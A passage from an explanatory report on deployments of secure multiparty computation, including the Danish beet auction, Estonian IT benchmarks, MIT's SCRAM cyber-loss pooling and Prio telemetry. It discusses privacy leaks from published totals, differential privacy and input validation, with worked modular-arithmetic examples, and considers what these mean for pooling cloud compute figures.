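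Bank 3 also gains an advantage over the other banks, because it can add back the 0.1 it left out and learn the true total of 0.6, while the others plan with 0.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, study self-interested parties who send their inputs, truthfully or not, to a trusted center that computes a result for everyone. If each party wants to be the only one who knows the sum, it has a reason to lie in this setting, since it can always correct the result for its own lie.

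McGrew, Porter and Shoham distinguish four things a party may want: to know the correct result, to keep others from knowing it, to keep its own input private, and to learn the inputs of others. Abbe and colleagues' argument is mostly about a firm's wish to keep its own input private. MPC can do that without affecting whether the firm wants to mislead its competitors. Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, likewise conclude that privacy techniques can't stop parties from changing their inputs unless the incentives are right. But they find that for some kinds of analysis, telling the truth is every party's best choice.

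Flood and colleagues point to research showing that people gain little by lying when no single input can change a result by much. A large cloud provider, however, might account for a third of the total, so a lie could change the result substantially. Its individual figures also would not be released later, as the banks' were, to reveal a lie, so a compute total would need some form of audit.

### What regulators did instead

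Abbe and colleagues expected banks to adopt their method voluntarily and "in short order". They compared it to Markit, a company that big dealers in credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against a borrower's default) helped set up in 2001 to pool their confidential prices. Markit shows that competing banks will share data when they all benefit. But those banks gave their data to a company they trusted, and the new protocol was meant to remove the need for one.

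As of December 2026, no regulator or group of banks appears to have used the method on confidential risk data. The closest official interest came in a staff working paper published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR). In it, Flood and colleagues suggested that bank supervisors from different countries use MPC to compute Herfindahl indexes for cross-border lending. The supervisors, who already hold their own banks' data, would take part instead of the banks. Flood and colleagues also wrote that Abbe and colleagues' protocol was no longer the state of the art in efficiency or security.

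*Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* (Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2020) noted that earlier work on MPC for financial risk, including the 2011 proposal, did not include implementations. Hastings and her coauthors wrote and tested software for a harder problem, working out which banks would fail if others couldn't pay their debts, but this was also research. *Privacy Technologies & The Digital Economy* (Bains and Gaidosch, March 2025), an International Monetary Fund primer for financial supervisors, still listed risk assessment as a possible use of MPC. Banks have started using MPC to detect fraud, according to Communications of the ACM.

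Regulators mostly kept collecting the raw data. The Senior Supervisors Group (SSG) moved its project on banks' largest trading partners to a central data hub at the Bank for International Settlements, according to its January 2014 report. OFR's *Office of the Director Letter* (2023) reports that the office built a system to receive and store confidential data. Supervisors can already order banks to hand over their figures, so they have less use for a method that hides those figures. They also like to decide what to look at as they go, but Flood and colleagues point out that MPC requires everyone to agree on the exact computation beforehand.

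The SSG report also found that banks were still failing to report these exposures consistently, promptly and accurately more than five years after Lehman's collapse. Supervisors could read these banks' figures and complain about them. In a masked total, the same mistakes would have gone unnoticed, even if every bank had tried to report truthfully.

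## Danish beet growers and Estonian IT firms: three operators with a stake in the result

In January 2008, Denmark's sugar-beet growers held an auction with more than a thousand bidders. The banks' protocol would not have suited them, because every bank has to respond twice and the masks cancel only in a sum. Finding the auction price meant comparing hidden totals as well as adding them up. Three operators did this for the growers. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, calls it the first large-scale practical use of MPC.

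### Why nobody could be the auctioneer

Danish growers sold their beets to Danisco, the country's only processor, under contracts that fixed how much each grower could deliver. Pagter reports in *Using Market Design and Cryptography to Enable New Business* that growers could trade these contracts but seldom did, and that buyers and sellers mostly found each other through paper ads and personal connections. Then the European Union cut its support for beet production and one of three factories closed. As a result, many growers near that factory wanted to sell their contracts.

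The growers needed a double auction. Buyers state how much they would buy at each possible price, and sellers state how much they would sell. As the price rises, supply grows and demand shrinks. The auctioneer finds the price at which supply equals demand, called the clearing price, and everyone trades at that price.

A bid shows roughly how profitably a farmer can grow beets. Danisco could have used that knowledge when it renegotiated the contracts. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that even the fear of this could have distorted the bids. But Danisco wouldn't leave the auction to the growers' association, DKS, because some contracts served as security for debts that growers owed to Danisco. A consultancy would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the bids and who would be responsible for a leak.

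The three operators were Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project that developed the system. None wanted responsibility for storing the bids or seriously expected the others to attack the system. The designers therefore assumed the operators would be semi-honest, which let each organisation "choose not to know" the bids.

### Hiding a number in a line

The auction used a kind of secret sharing that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose a grower wants to buy 12 tonnes at some price. The arithmetic is modulo 101 this time, because the method needs a prime number. The grower's computer picks a random slope, say 37, and draws the line 12 + 37x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, which no operator receives. Operator 1 gets the height at x = 1, which is 49, operator 2 gets the height at x = 2, which is 86, and operator 3 gets the height at x = 3, which is 123, or 22 modulo 101.

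Any two operators can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. Between operators 1 and 2 the line rises by 37, from 49 to 86, so the secret, one step back from 49, is 12. Operator 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that takes the line to 49.

The number of shares needed to recover a secret is called the threshold. It is two here, while the additive scheme that split 12 into 37, 81 and 94 needs all three shares. The lower threshold means that the data can still be recovered if one operator loses its share, but also that two colluding operators can uncover everything.

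In return, the operators can multiply hidden numbers. Suppose a second grower wants to buy 30 tonnes and his computer picks a slope of 55.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first grower's 12 | 49 | 86 | 22 | 12 |
| Shares of the second grower's 30 | 85 | 39 | 94 | 30 |
| Each operator adds its two shares | 33 | 24 | 15 | 42 |
| Each operator multiplies its two shares | 24 | 21 | 48 | 57 |

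The sums 33, 24 and 15 fall by 9 at each step, so they lie on a line whose height at x = 0 is 42, the total demand. The products lie on a parabola, whose height at x = 0 is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third: 72 − 63 + 48 = 57. This is correct because 12 × 30 = 360, which is 57 modulo 101. The Danish system used a 65-bit prime, large enough to keep its results from wrapping around like this.

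Three points determine a parabola, so three operators are just enough. To keep the product secret, each operator splits its own value into new shares, and the three combine these into shares of the product that lie on a line again and can be used in the next step. Hiding each bid in a parabola would have raised the threshold to three, but the products would then have lain on a curve that takes five points to determine, so the designers would have needed five operators.

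### Twelve comparisons

The auction allowed 4,000 prices. For each one, the operators added up their shares of all the buyers' amounts and all the sellers' amounts, which gave them total demand and total supply in hidden form. They compared the two at a price in the middle of the range. If demand was larger, the clearing price had to be higher, and they could ignore the lower half. Each comparison halved the number of prices left, so about 12 comparisons were enough.

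The operators couldn't subtract supply from demand and look at the difference, because Danisco would have learned something about the market at a price where nobody was going to trade. Instead, they jointly generated a random number whose binary digits existed only as shares, used it to mask the difference, and revealed the masked value. They then multiplied and added shares of the digits to work out whether demand was at least as large as supply, and revealed only that result. This gave away nothing beyond the clearing price, because anyone who knows that price already knows that demand is larger below it and supply is larger above it.

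The operators revealed the price and the amount each bidder would trade at that price, but not what the bidders would have done at other prices. Bogetoft and colleagues had considered a simpler design, in which one party would shuffle the encrypted bids and another would decrypt them without knowing whose they were. They rejected it because even anonymous bids would have shown how much growers wanted to trade at every price. A monopolist such as Danisco could use that information, for example when pricing a change in its processing capacity.

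The growers entered their bids in a small program on a web page, which split the numbers into shares and encrypted each share for one operator. A central database held the encrypted shares until bidding closed, so the operators' servers didn't have to be online. On January 14, 2008, representatives of the three operators each plugged a USB stick holding a private key into their own laptop and ran the computation over a local network connecting the three laptops. There were 1,229 bidders, who could each bid to buy, to sell or both, and the computation involved about 9 million numbers. It took about 30 minutes (ERCIM News, 2008), most of which the laptops spent decrypting shares (Talviste, 2015, *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*).

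Talviste also writes that about 25 tonnes of production rights changed hands, but the original paper he cites gives about 25,000 tonnes, as does ERCIM News. The smaller figure would come to only 20 kilograms per bidder, and the sample bid in ERCIM News is from someone willing to buy 100 tonnes. So 25,000 tonnes is almost certainly right, and Talviste uses it in his later doctoral thesis. Pagter, who worked on the auction, specifies that these were tonnes of sugar. A screenshot in ERCIM News shows only about 2,000 tonnes for sale at the clearing price, but it may come from a test.

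### What the growers were relying on

After the growers submitted their bids, an online survey asked whether keeping the bids confidential was important to them. Bogetoft and colleagues report that 35% agreed strongly, 43% agreed, 18% didn't know, 2% disagreed and 1% disagreed strongly. Partisia, a company founded by people from the auction team, reports that 86% were satisfied with the confidentiality they got.

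Bogetoft and colleagues warn against reading this as support for MPC itself, since most farmers would not have known what it was. The survey also missed any growers who stayed away because they didn't trust the auction. The answers don't show whether the bidders would have acted differently with an ordinary auctioneer.

With a threshold of two, any two of the three operators could recover every bid, so DKS, the growers' own association, couldn't keep the bids secret by itself. If SIMAP's researchers had sided with Danisco, DKS couldn't have stopped them, however carefully it guarded its key. Danisco and DKS were unlikely to conspire because their interests clashed, so secrecy depended largely on the researchers, who, like the university in Boston, had a reputation to protect.

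The operators were also less independent than the design suggests. Talviste explains in *Applying Secure Multi-party Computation in Practice* (2016) that they didn't install the MPC software themselves and were responsible only for keeping their private keys secret. They had no contracts with each other about the computation. Danisco and DKS each had a key, but once they plugged it in, they were trusting the researchers' program to do only what it was supposed to do.

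### The Estonian benchmarks

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) had more than 60 member companies in 2011. The government published their annual figures, but by then the data was more than half a year old, which is a long time in the IT business. Members wanted to compare themselves with the best firms in the industry sooner, so ITL planned to collect turnover, headcount, export share and value added twice a year, and labour costs, training costs and profit once a year.

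ITL first planned to have its board collect the figures, remove the names and circulate the rest, but the board was made up of the heads of competing companies. According to Cybernetica's *In Depth Industry Market Analysis and Reports using Sharemind Technologies*, most members wanted protection against larger companies abusing smaller companies' data. Talviste adds in a doctoral thesis that the original plan might have given members a reason to lie or not take part.

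ITL instead used Sharemind, an MPC system that splits each number into three additive shares. Three ITL members hosted the servers: Cybernetica, which supplied the technology, and the hosting companies Microlink and Zone Media. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson write in *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* that members were chosen because they would benefit from the results, knew how to run a server, and wouldn't collude, since their own figures were in the system too.

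That last reason is weaker than it sounds. A host that contributes data has an incentive to protect its own figures, but as a competitor it also has an incentive to look at everyone else's. Two hosts could collude by sharing what they learned about the other firms.

ITL invited 29 companies to take part in the first round, in February 2011. *Deploying secure multiparty computation for joint data analysis* (Talviste, 2011) reports that only seven had filled in the form for the whole of 2010 by the original deadline. After two extensions, 17 had filled in that form and 12 the form for the second half of the year. ITL had dropped the question about profit because 2010 was a crisis year and a bad result might have put companies off. Profit belonged only on the annual form, and ITL used the system just twice, both times in 2011, so it may never have collected profit figures.

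### Sorting without looking

The servers sorted each set of figures separately, from largest to smallest, so that nobody could match a company's turnover with its headcount across a row. They didn't compute totals.

To sort hidden numbers, the servers repeatedly compare two neighbours and swap them if the second is larger. Suppose the neighbours are 12 and 30. The comparison produces a hidden digit, which is 1 if the first number is larger and 0 if it isn't, so here it is 0. The servers multiply the first number by this digit and the second by one minus the digit, then add the results to get the new first number: 12 × 0 + 30 × 1 = 30. Exchanging the two multipliers gives the new second number, 12. The servers do the same arithmetic whether or not the numbers change places, so the steps don't reveal whether a swap happened.

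The board then received the sorted lists in readable form and passed them on to the members, so everyone could see every company's actual figures, though without names. One member recognised five of its own figures in the report but couldn't find its labour costs. Talviste thinks the member had probably forgotten what it entered. Although the servers worked on hidden numbers, competitors could probably identify some of the figures too, at least at the top of each list, where a company known to be the largest employer would be easy to spot.

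After seeing the lists, the board asked for ratios such as value added per employee, and for a comparison between the two periods. The team could identify the eleven companies that had filled in both forms because each entry carried a readable company number next to the shares. This flexibility made the Estonian system much more useful than the one in Boston, where the council couldn't add an indicator after a session had begun. But the Estonian companies had submitted their figures before anyone had decided on these analyses.

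### Three servers and one administrator

The three hosts provided their servers for free and wanted to spend as little effort on them as possible, so a single administrator set up all three and ran the computations. Talviste acknowledged in 2015 that this person "could potentially recombine the original input", though nothing suggests that anyone did.

According to Talviste's doctoral thesis, Cybernetica had administrative access to the other two servers because it had helped to set them up. In practice, the members were trusting one company, which was also one of the contributors. They had wanted to avoid this when the board was going to collect the data. Even if the administrator was honest, a thief with the administrator's passwords could have gained the same access.

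The members had little chance of noticing that the separation between the operators was incomplete. Their user manual said that each of the three operators would store one part of every figure and that none would see the figures themselves. Twelve companies answered a questionnaire during the second round. Eight had read the material about security, and seven said they had submitted their data because of the security measures. The other five would have submitted it anyway. The promise of separate operators therefore seems to have persuaded some companies.

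Bogdanov and colleagues disclosed the problem themselves and wrote that each host should maintain its own server in all future deployments. The hosts did so in a later Estonian study, with two government IT agencies and Cybernetica each deploying a server on their own premises. In that 2015 study, researchers used a newer version of Sharemind to link tax and education records and find out whether IT students were dropping out because they had jobs. The tax board agreed to upload real records only after an audit of the code, according to a Cybernetica presentation.

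The difference may be that the tax board had a legal duty to keep its records secret and could refuse to take part until it was satisfied. The ITL members each risked only their own figures, in a free project run by people they knew. Sharing an administrator saved everyone work, and nobody outside the project was checking.

The board also needed only one administrator's agreement to run the analyses it later requested. If three separate administrators had been needed to start the computation, any of them could have refused to run an analysis that the contributors hadn't agreed to.

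### Why one system lasted and the other didn't

After the first round, ITL's board said it was pleased and wanted to collect the figures twice a year for the long term. But ITL used the system only twice, though Bogdanov and colleagues described it as in continuous use. Talviste wrote in 2015 that after that the board no longer felt a need for the extra privacy and "switched to a more open method".

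His doctoral thesis, a year later, gives another reason. The board had concluded that Estonian IT companies were too different from each other for an anonymous survey. Of 70 members, at most 18 were comparable, and not all of those took part. Both reasons could be true. An anonymous list of 17 mostly dissimilar firms doesn't help much if a company wants to compare itself with three similar ones, and adding names would make it more useful.

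The results may also have mattered little to the members. Cybernetica reports that nearly all survey respondents would use the results to make decisions, but in the second-round questionnaire only 1 of the 12 companies said it did. Eight said they learned about the state of the industry from the results, and three couldn't tell whether they benefited. The companies also had less to hide than it might seem, since all seven indicators would become public about half a year later.

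The Danish auction lasted much longer. According to Partisia, it ran every year until 2015, "when it was no longer needed". Growers who wanted to buy or sell production rights had a reason to come back. Danisco and DKS still had opposing interests, so neither could easily let the other take over as auctioneer. In Estonia, the board could return to a simpler method once enough members stopped objecting.

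A compute total would be more like the Estonian benchmarks than the Danish beet auction, because it would give the providers background information rather than complete a trade. But the providers would have more to hide than the Estonian firms did, because the Estonian firms' individual figures were published half a year later and the providers' figures would not be.

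## MIT's pooling of cyber losses: what results from six firms gave away

Large companies seldom say much about the cyberattacks they suffer. They worry about their public image and don't want competitors to learn how they protect themselves, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. So a company can't easily find out how its defences compare with those of its peers, or which failures cost the most. In 2020 a team at MIT that included Andrew Lo, a coauthor of the three-bank proposal, persuaded a few very large companies to pool this information. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's platform, whose name stands for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement.

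In Denmark and Estonia, the contributors had to trust a few operators not to pool their shares, but in SCRAM every contributor holds part of the key.

### A key in several pieces

SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers (ciphertexts) without decrypting them. The firms jointly create a public key and use it to encrypt their figures. Each firm makes its own share of the matching secret key and keeps it private, so the whole key never exists in one place. A central server adds up the ciphertexts, and all the firms must use their key shares to decrypt the result. This is a form of threshold decryption, which can also be set up to require only some of the key holders.

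In a toy version with three firms, the arithmetic is modulo 101 and everyone knows the number 5. Each firm picks a secret key share, multiplies it by 5 and publishes the product. The three products add up to 88, which is the joint public key. To encrypt its loss, a firm picks a random number and sends the server two values: 5 times the random number, and the loss plus 88 times the random number.

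| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key share | 7 | 20 | 31 | 58 |
| Published product (5 × key share) | 35 | 100 | 54 | 88 |
| Loss | 12 | 30 | 8 | 50 |
| Random number | 3 | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| First value sent (5 × random number) | 15 | 50 | 20 | 85 |
| Second value sent (88 × random number + loss) | 74 | 1 | 57 | 31 |
| Contribution to opening (85 × key share) | 90 | 84 | 9 | 82 |

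The server adds up the values it received and gets 85 and 31. The 31 is the total loss plus a mask. To remove the mask, each firm multiplies 85 by its key share and publishes the answer. These answers add up to 82, and 31 − 82 = −51, which is 50 modulo 101, the true total.

The 82 matches the mask because both are 5 × 17 × 58. The firms built the mask by multiplying 88 (5 × 58) by random numbers that add up to 17. They removed it by multiplying 85 (5 × 17) by key shares that add up to 58, so nobody had to know the 17 or the 58.

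The toy example isn't secure, since anyone can divide 35 by 5 to find the first firm's key share. Real systems of this type prevent this by using long lists of numbers and adding small random errors to them.

As long as one firm guards its key share, nobody can decrypt its entry directly, even if the server and all the other firms work together. Boston's employers didn't have this protection. But a SCRAM firm still has to be careful about what it helps decrypt, because a malicious server could pass off firm 1's values, 15 and 74, as the total. If all three firms helped decrypt them, they would reveal firm 1's loss of 12. A firm can prevent this by adding up the ciphertexts itself, provided the server shows them to everyone. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the researchers as saying that participants guarantee their own security by agreeing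 to unlock only the result.

This also gives every firm a veto over later analyses, which the Estonian companies lacked when their association's board asked for extra ratios. But a single firm that loses its key share or changes its mind can stop everyone from seeing the total.

### The 2020 pilot

De Castro and colleagues ran two computations with six companies that averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. One counted how many of the firms had adopted each of 171 security measures. The other linked the losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the companies' staff entered the data by hand on computers with no network connection. It describes the system, SCRAM, as a "relatively simple prototype" that could only count and add.

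MIT News and Help Net Security both report seven companies. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* mentions that one firm had formatted its data wrongly, so probably seven firms contributed and the researchers had to leave one out. If that inference is right, the formatting error was the kind of unfixable mistake that worried the Boston team.

Three kinds of failure had each cost the firms more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, failing to block traffic through unauthorised ports (the numbered channels by which computers exchange data), and failing to make proper use of activity logs. Yet all six firms said that they blocked unauthorised ports. This finding was useful because it showed that attackers were still getting past a defence that every firm had in place. But a count of six out of six, like a count of zero, reveals every firm's answer to anyone who knows which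 firms took part.

Many of the companies the team approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing data. Waiting is sensible for any one company, but it leaves the firms that go first with the least protection, because the fewest other firms' losses are pooled with theirs. The researchers hoped to reach 70 or 80 companies, and acknowledged that a larger sample would make the results less likely to reveal the size of a single incident.

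### Working back from the totals

In *Advancing SCRAM* (2024), a master's-level study of the platform at MIT, Magrefty showed that the published aggregates revealed sensitive information about individual participants. He used linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under given constraints. He accepted that the encryption kept each firm's data confidential and that nobody could decrypt the results without the firms' permission.

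A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three firms each had one incident, and the platform splits the loss from an incident equally among the security measures that failed. It publishes only these totals:

| Failed measure | Number of incidents | Losses, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 2 | 9 |
| Backups | 2 | 8 |
| Passwords | 2 | 5 |

Each measure failed in two of the three incidents. If two measures, such as training and backups, had failed in the same two incidents, the losses attributed to them would be equal. No two measures had equal losses, so each incident must have involved a different pair of measures.

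The losses add up to $22 million. Training's $9 million is half the cost of the two incidents in which it failed, so those two cost $18 million and the third cost $4 million. By the same reasoning, the incident that didn't involve backups cost $6 million and the one that didn't involve passwords cost $12 million. Someone who took no part in the computation can therefore work out all three losses exactly. Every number in the table covers at least two firms, so a rule that suppressed figures with fewer than two contributors would not have prevented this.

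The totals don't show which firm lost $12 million, but a news report about an attack might.

With real data, there are usually too few totals to determine every firm's loss. An attacker can still use linear programming to combine the totals with other knowledge, for example that losses can't be negative or that a certain firm's loss was below $5 million, and find the smallest and largest loss a given firm could have had. The closer these two figures are, the more precisely the attacker knows the firm's loss, and if they are equal, the attacker knows it exactly. A group of firms could run the same test on made-up figures before deciding what to publish.

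### Twenty-five firms, three of them with losses

A later SCRAM round included 25 large US firms with combined annual revenues of $23 billion, all members of the same industry association for sharing security information. The computation produced 161 totals, including the average rating for each of 22 security measures, the number of firms at each rating, and the losses attributed to each measure. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues used these results to build a model that each firm could use to estimate its own risk.

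Having 25 contributors rather than six protected the firms that had lost money less than it might seem. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the 25 reported only four incidents with losses above $5,000, and these came from three firms. The other 22 had no such losses to enter, so each of the three had its losses combined with those of only two others.

The researchers themselves worked backwards from the totals, because their model needed the size of the largest loss. They knew that the losses came to $580,000, that one firm had lost between $5,000 and $50,000, and that the other two had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000. They subtracted $50,000 for the smallest loss and $50,000 for the second firm, which left $480,000, and rounded this down to $450,000 to allow for the uncertainty.

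This is an estimate rather than a limit. Based on the total and the ranges alone, the worst-hit firm lost between $265,000 and $500,000. But Reynolds and colleagues also published the losses by measure: $325,000 for checking employees' skills, $90,000 for training, $75,000 for each of two backup measures, and $15,000 for multifactor authentication (asking for more than a password at login). As in the invented example, the platform split each loss equally among the measures that had failed.

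These figures show that no single incident can have cost more than $325,000, which is the limit for an incident that involved only one measure. If an incident involved two, neither share can exceed the second-largest figure, $90,000, so it cost at most $180,000. The same reasoning gives at most $225,000 for three measures, $300,000 for four and $75,000 for all five. The $450,000 could therefore be right only if it combines the two incidents that one firm reported, but the researchers' simulation uses it as a typical size for a single large incident.

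These disclosures probably did the firms little harm. The losses were tiny compared with their revenues, and the researchers didn't name the association or its members. Cloud providers would have less protection, because everyone would know who the five contributors were and could compare the results with Epoch AI's estimates.

### Why random noise costs so much

The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise. Its formal definition compares two cases that differ only in whether one firm's data is included. For every possible result, the probability in one case may be at most e^ε times the probability in the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who sees the result can't learn very much about whether the firm's data was included, no matter what else the attacker knows.

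The amount of noise depends on how much one firm can change the result, which for a count is at most one. The standard method then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to 1/ε. With ε = 1, the count is off by 1 on average, and by more than 1 about 37% of the time.

The noise is the same size whether six firms take part or six thousand. An error of one is negligible in a count of 6,000, but among six firms it shifts the result by 17 percentage points, enough to turn "half of our peers do this" into "two-thirds of our peers do this".

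The problem gets much worse when the same firms contribute to many counts, because every noisy result reveals a little more and the epsilons add up. To keep the total at 1 for all 171 measures in the pilot, the simplest approach gives each count an ε of 1/171. The average error in each count is then 171, though no count can be higher than 6. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but it stays far above a usable level.

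The noise added to a sum has to be large enough to hide the largest figure any contributor might enter. Google's capacity of about 5 million H100-equivalents would require noise that averages at least 5 million when ε = 1. The five hyperscalers together had about 14 million at the end of 2025, so the published total would typically be wrong by a third or more, which is less accurate than the estimates outsiders can already make from Nvidia's accounts.

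A larger ε would make the total more accurate but sharply weaken the protection. With ε = 5, the average error would fall to 1 million, while the permitted factor would rise from 2.7 to about 148.

### Two attempts at a substitute

Pence (2022), in *Beyond Cryptography*, looked for an alternative to differential privacy that would suit SCRAM's few contributors and their low tolerance for noise. He proposed "deniable privacy" for counts and concluded that it balanced accuracy and privacy properly for the platform. But SCRAM also publishes losses, which are probably more sensitive than counts. Differential privacy's two most useful properties are that it holds whatever the attacker knows and that one can calculate how much protection remains after several releases. An alternative won't necessarily have either. In 2024, Magrefty still found that SCRAM offered no guarantee about what its results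 would reveal.

Magrefty based his own guarantees partly on differential privacy and partly on preventing singling out, which means finding a description that fits exactly one record, such as "lost more than $300,000 because of poorly trained staff". Preventing singling out is a weaker goal than differential privacy. Results that are each safe by this standard can be unsafe together, which is the problem SCRAM started with. The formal definition also treats the records as random draws from a large population, an assumption that may be reasonable for hospital patients but fits Amazon, Microsoft and Google poorly.

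He then proposed two techniques for small datasets. One turns a number into yes-or-no questions and applies randomised response, a method long used in surveys that ask embarrassing questions. In its classic form, each firm secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the firm tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Any firm that said yes can therefore claim that the coin decided its answer. The analyst knows the odds of that and corrects for them.

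The correction works well only in large groups. If three of six firms would truthfully say yes, the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so results of 1 or 5 would be ordinary. Adding Laplace noise to the finished count, with the same ε, gives a standard deviation of about 1.3. Magrefty designed his version to lose less accuracy than this, but any method that makes individual answers deniable must allow some to be wrong, and with only six firms there are few other answers to average out the errors.

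His other technique groups similar figures into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. In the invented example, the losses of $4 million and $6 million might form one cluster with an average of $5 million. Putting the $12 million loss in its own cluster would reveal it, while grouping it with the $6 million loss would give an average of $9 million, which describes neither firm well. The largest cloud provider's figure could easily be an outlier like this. Sorting figures into clusters also requires comparing them, so the firms would need a more complicated protocol than SCRAM's additions, or someone they trusted to see the figures.

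Magrefty argues that these techniques make private computation on small datasets feasible. This may well be true for groups of a few dozen firms. But with five providers of very different sizes, publishing fewer totals would probably achieve more than finding better ways to add noise to many of them.

### The municipal rounds

SCRAM's largest known group consisted of local governments. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, by Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, used data on the defences, incidents and losses of 83 municipalities. Weitzner, a member of the team, gives the number as 84 in the 2024 lecture *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*.

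With 84 municipalities contributing, counts of security measures are fairly safe and could even have some noise added, since an error of one is only about 1.2 percentage points. Loss totals are less safe because incidents are rare. Weitzner gives an average of 0.016 incidents per municipality per year, at $157,688 each, which comes to between one and two incidents a year across the group. The total for a single year could therefore be one town's loss, with every other town contributing zero.

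A count of very large training runs would have the same weakness, but installed capacity is better in this respect because every provider has some.

In all these rounds, firms reported their own figures. The platform checked that each file was in order before upload, but couldn't check whether its contents were true. The 25 firms were somewhat surprised by how small their combined losses were. Several suggested that firms willing to join such a study have better security than most, and Reynolds and colleagues agree that this is likely. But the total would also be small if some firms had left out their worst incidents.

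The municipal figures raise a similar doubt. The municipalities scored 72 out of 100 for adopting multifactor authentication, while the 215 organisations in a separate insurance survey scored 24. The scores for staff training were 78 and 35. Weitzner warns that the surveys used different methods and aren't directly comparable, so the gap may exist because the municipalities answered different questions. The municipalities may also have overrated themselves. The researchers had only the totals, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

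## Private telemetry: checking inputs that nobody may see

Boston's council could see that a total was absurd but couldn't tell whose entry to remove. Makers of browsers and phones have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they collect totals from millions of devices with unknown and sometimes hostile owners. Their engineers have found a way for servers to check a number without seeing it, and several technology companies already use such systems.

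Telemetry is the usage data that software sends back to its vendor, such as how often a browser crashes. The vendor usually needs only totals but ordinarily stores every device's report, which creates a database that attackers would want to steal. An older remedy is randomised response, the coin-toss method that Magrefty adapted for SCRAM. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) shows how inaccurate this can be. Suppose 1% of a million phones have a sensitive app, and each phone reverses its yes-or-no answer 49% of the time. About a third of the time, the vendor would wrongly conclude that no phone has the app. Reversing fewer answers would give a better estimate but reveal more about each user.

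Their system, Prio, instead has two servers as the operators and uses the same kind of secret sharing that added 12 and 30 in the first example. It hides every device's number as long as at least one server is honest, and it adds a check on each number.

### One false entry among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 browsers report how many times they crashed this week, and the true total is 2,300. If someone alters a browser that never crashed so that it reports 5,000, the total becomes 7,300, and the developers start looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Neither server can see that the entry is too large, because a share of 5,000 looks as random as a share of 5. Modular arithmetic also lets the attacker subtract. Reporting a number 2,300 below the modulus would bring the total to zero.

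Prio prevents this by making each browser prove that its number is in an allowed range, say 0 to 10. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the current version, Prio3. The browser sends its number as a list of digits, each 0 or 1. For a maximum of 10 there are four digits, worth 1, 2, 4 and 3. A browser that crashed 6 times sends 0, 1, 1, 0, because 2 + 4 = 6. The four values add up to 10, so no list of zeros and ones can represent a number above 10 or below 0.

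The browser splits each digit into two shares. Each server multiplies its shares by 1, 2, 4 and 3 and adds the results, which gives it a share of the 6. The servers then only have to check that every hidden digit is 0 or 1.

### Checking a digit without seeing it

A number b is 0 or 1 only if b × (b − 1) = 0. In this example, the third digit is 1 and the arithmetic is modulo 101. The browser picks a random number, 40, and draws a line whose height is 40 at x = 0 and 1, the digit, at x = 1. It then multiplies the line's height at every point by that height minus one, which gives a parabola whose height at x = 1 is 1 × 0 = 0. The browser splits the digit, the random number and the parabola's three coefficients between the two servers.

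The servers wait until then to pick a random point, say x = 7. Each server computes its part of three heights from its own shares, and the two exchange the results.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (stays hidden) | 64 | 38 | 1 |
| Random number (stays hidden) | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Parabola's height at x = 1 | 32 | 69 | 0 |
| Line's height at x = 7 | 55 | 15 | 70 |
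| Parabola's height at x = 7 | 35 | 48 | 83 |

The parabola has height 0 at x = 1, as it should. It also matches the line at x = 7, because 70 × 69 = 4,830, which is 83 modulo 101. The servers accept the digit. They have learned nothing else about it, since a digit of 0 with a different random number would have produced the same three sums. (They must never pick x = 1, where the line's height is the digit itself.)

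Suppose a cheating browser hides a 9 where the digit should be. The correct parabola would have height 9 × 8 = 72 at x = 1, so the servers would reject it. The browser therefore has to send a false parabola, perhaps the one from the honest example, which has height 83 at x = 7. But the browser's line now has height 25 at x = 7, and 25 × 24 = 600, which is 95 modulo 101, so the servers reject this parabola too.

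The cheat succeeds only if the false parabola meets the correct one at the point the servers choose. Two different parabolas meet at no more than two points, so the chance here is at most 2 in 100. With the 64-bit prime that Prio3 uses for sums, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. Prio3 saves work by running a single, longer curve through all the digits and testing them together.

To enter 5,000 in four digits, the attacker needs at least one digit other than 0 or 1. The servers discard the attacker's report and add up the other 999, which gives the correct total of 2,300.

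Prio takes little computing. When Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran the original version on five servers around the world, it was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, compared with 267 times slower for a system using older proofs. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, each device needed 26 milliseconds to prepare its report.

The proofs can also link two entries. A device can enter both its number and the square of that number, and prove that the two match. The two totals give the variance. They would also give cloud providers the Herfindahl index without a second round, in which a provider could enter a false market share. But these totals would reveal just as much about the individual figures as the banks' two sums did.

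### What the proof lets through

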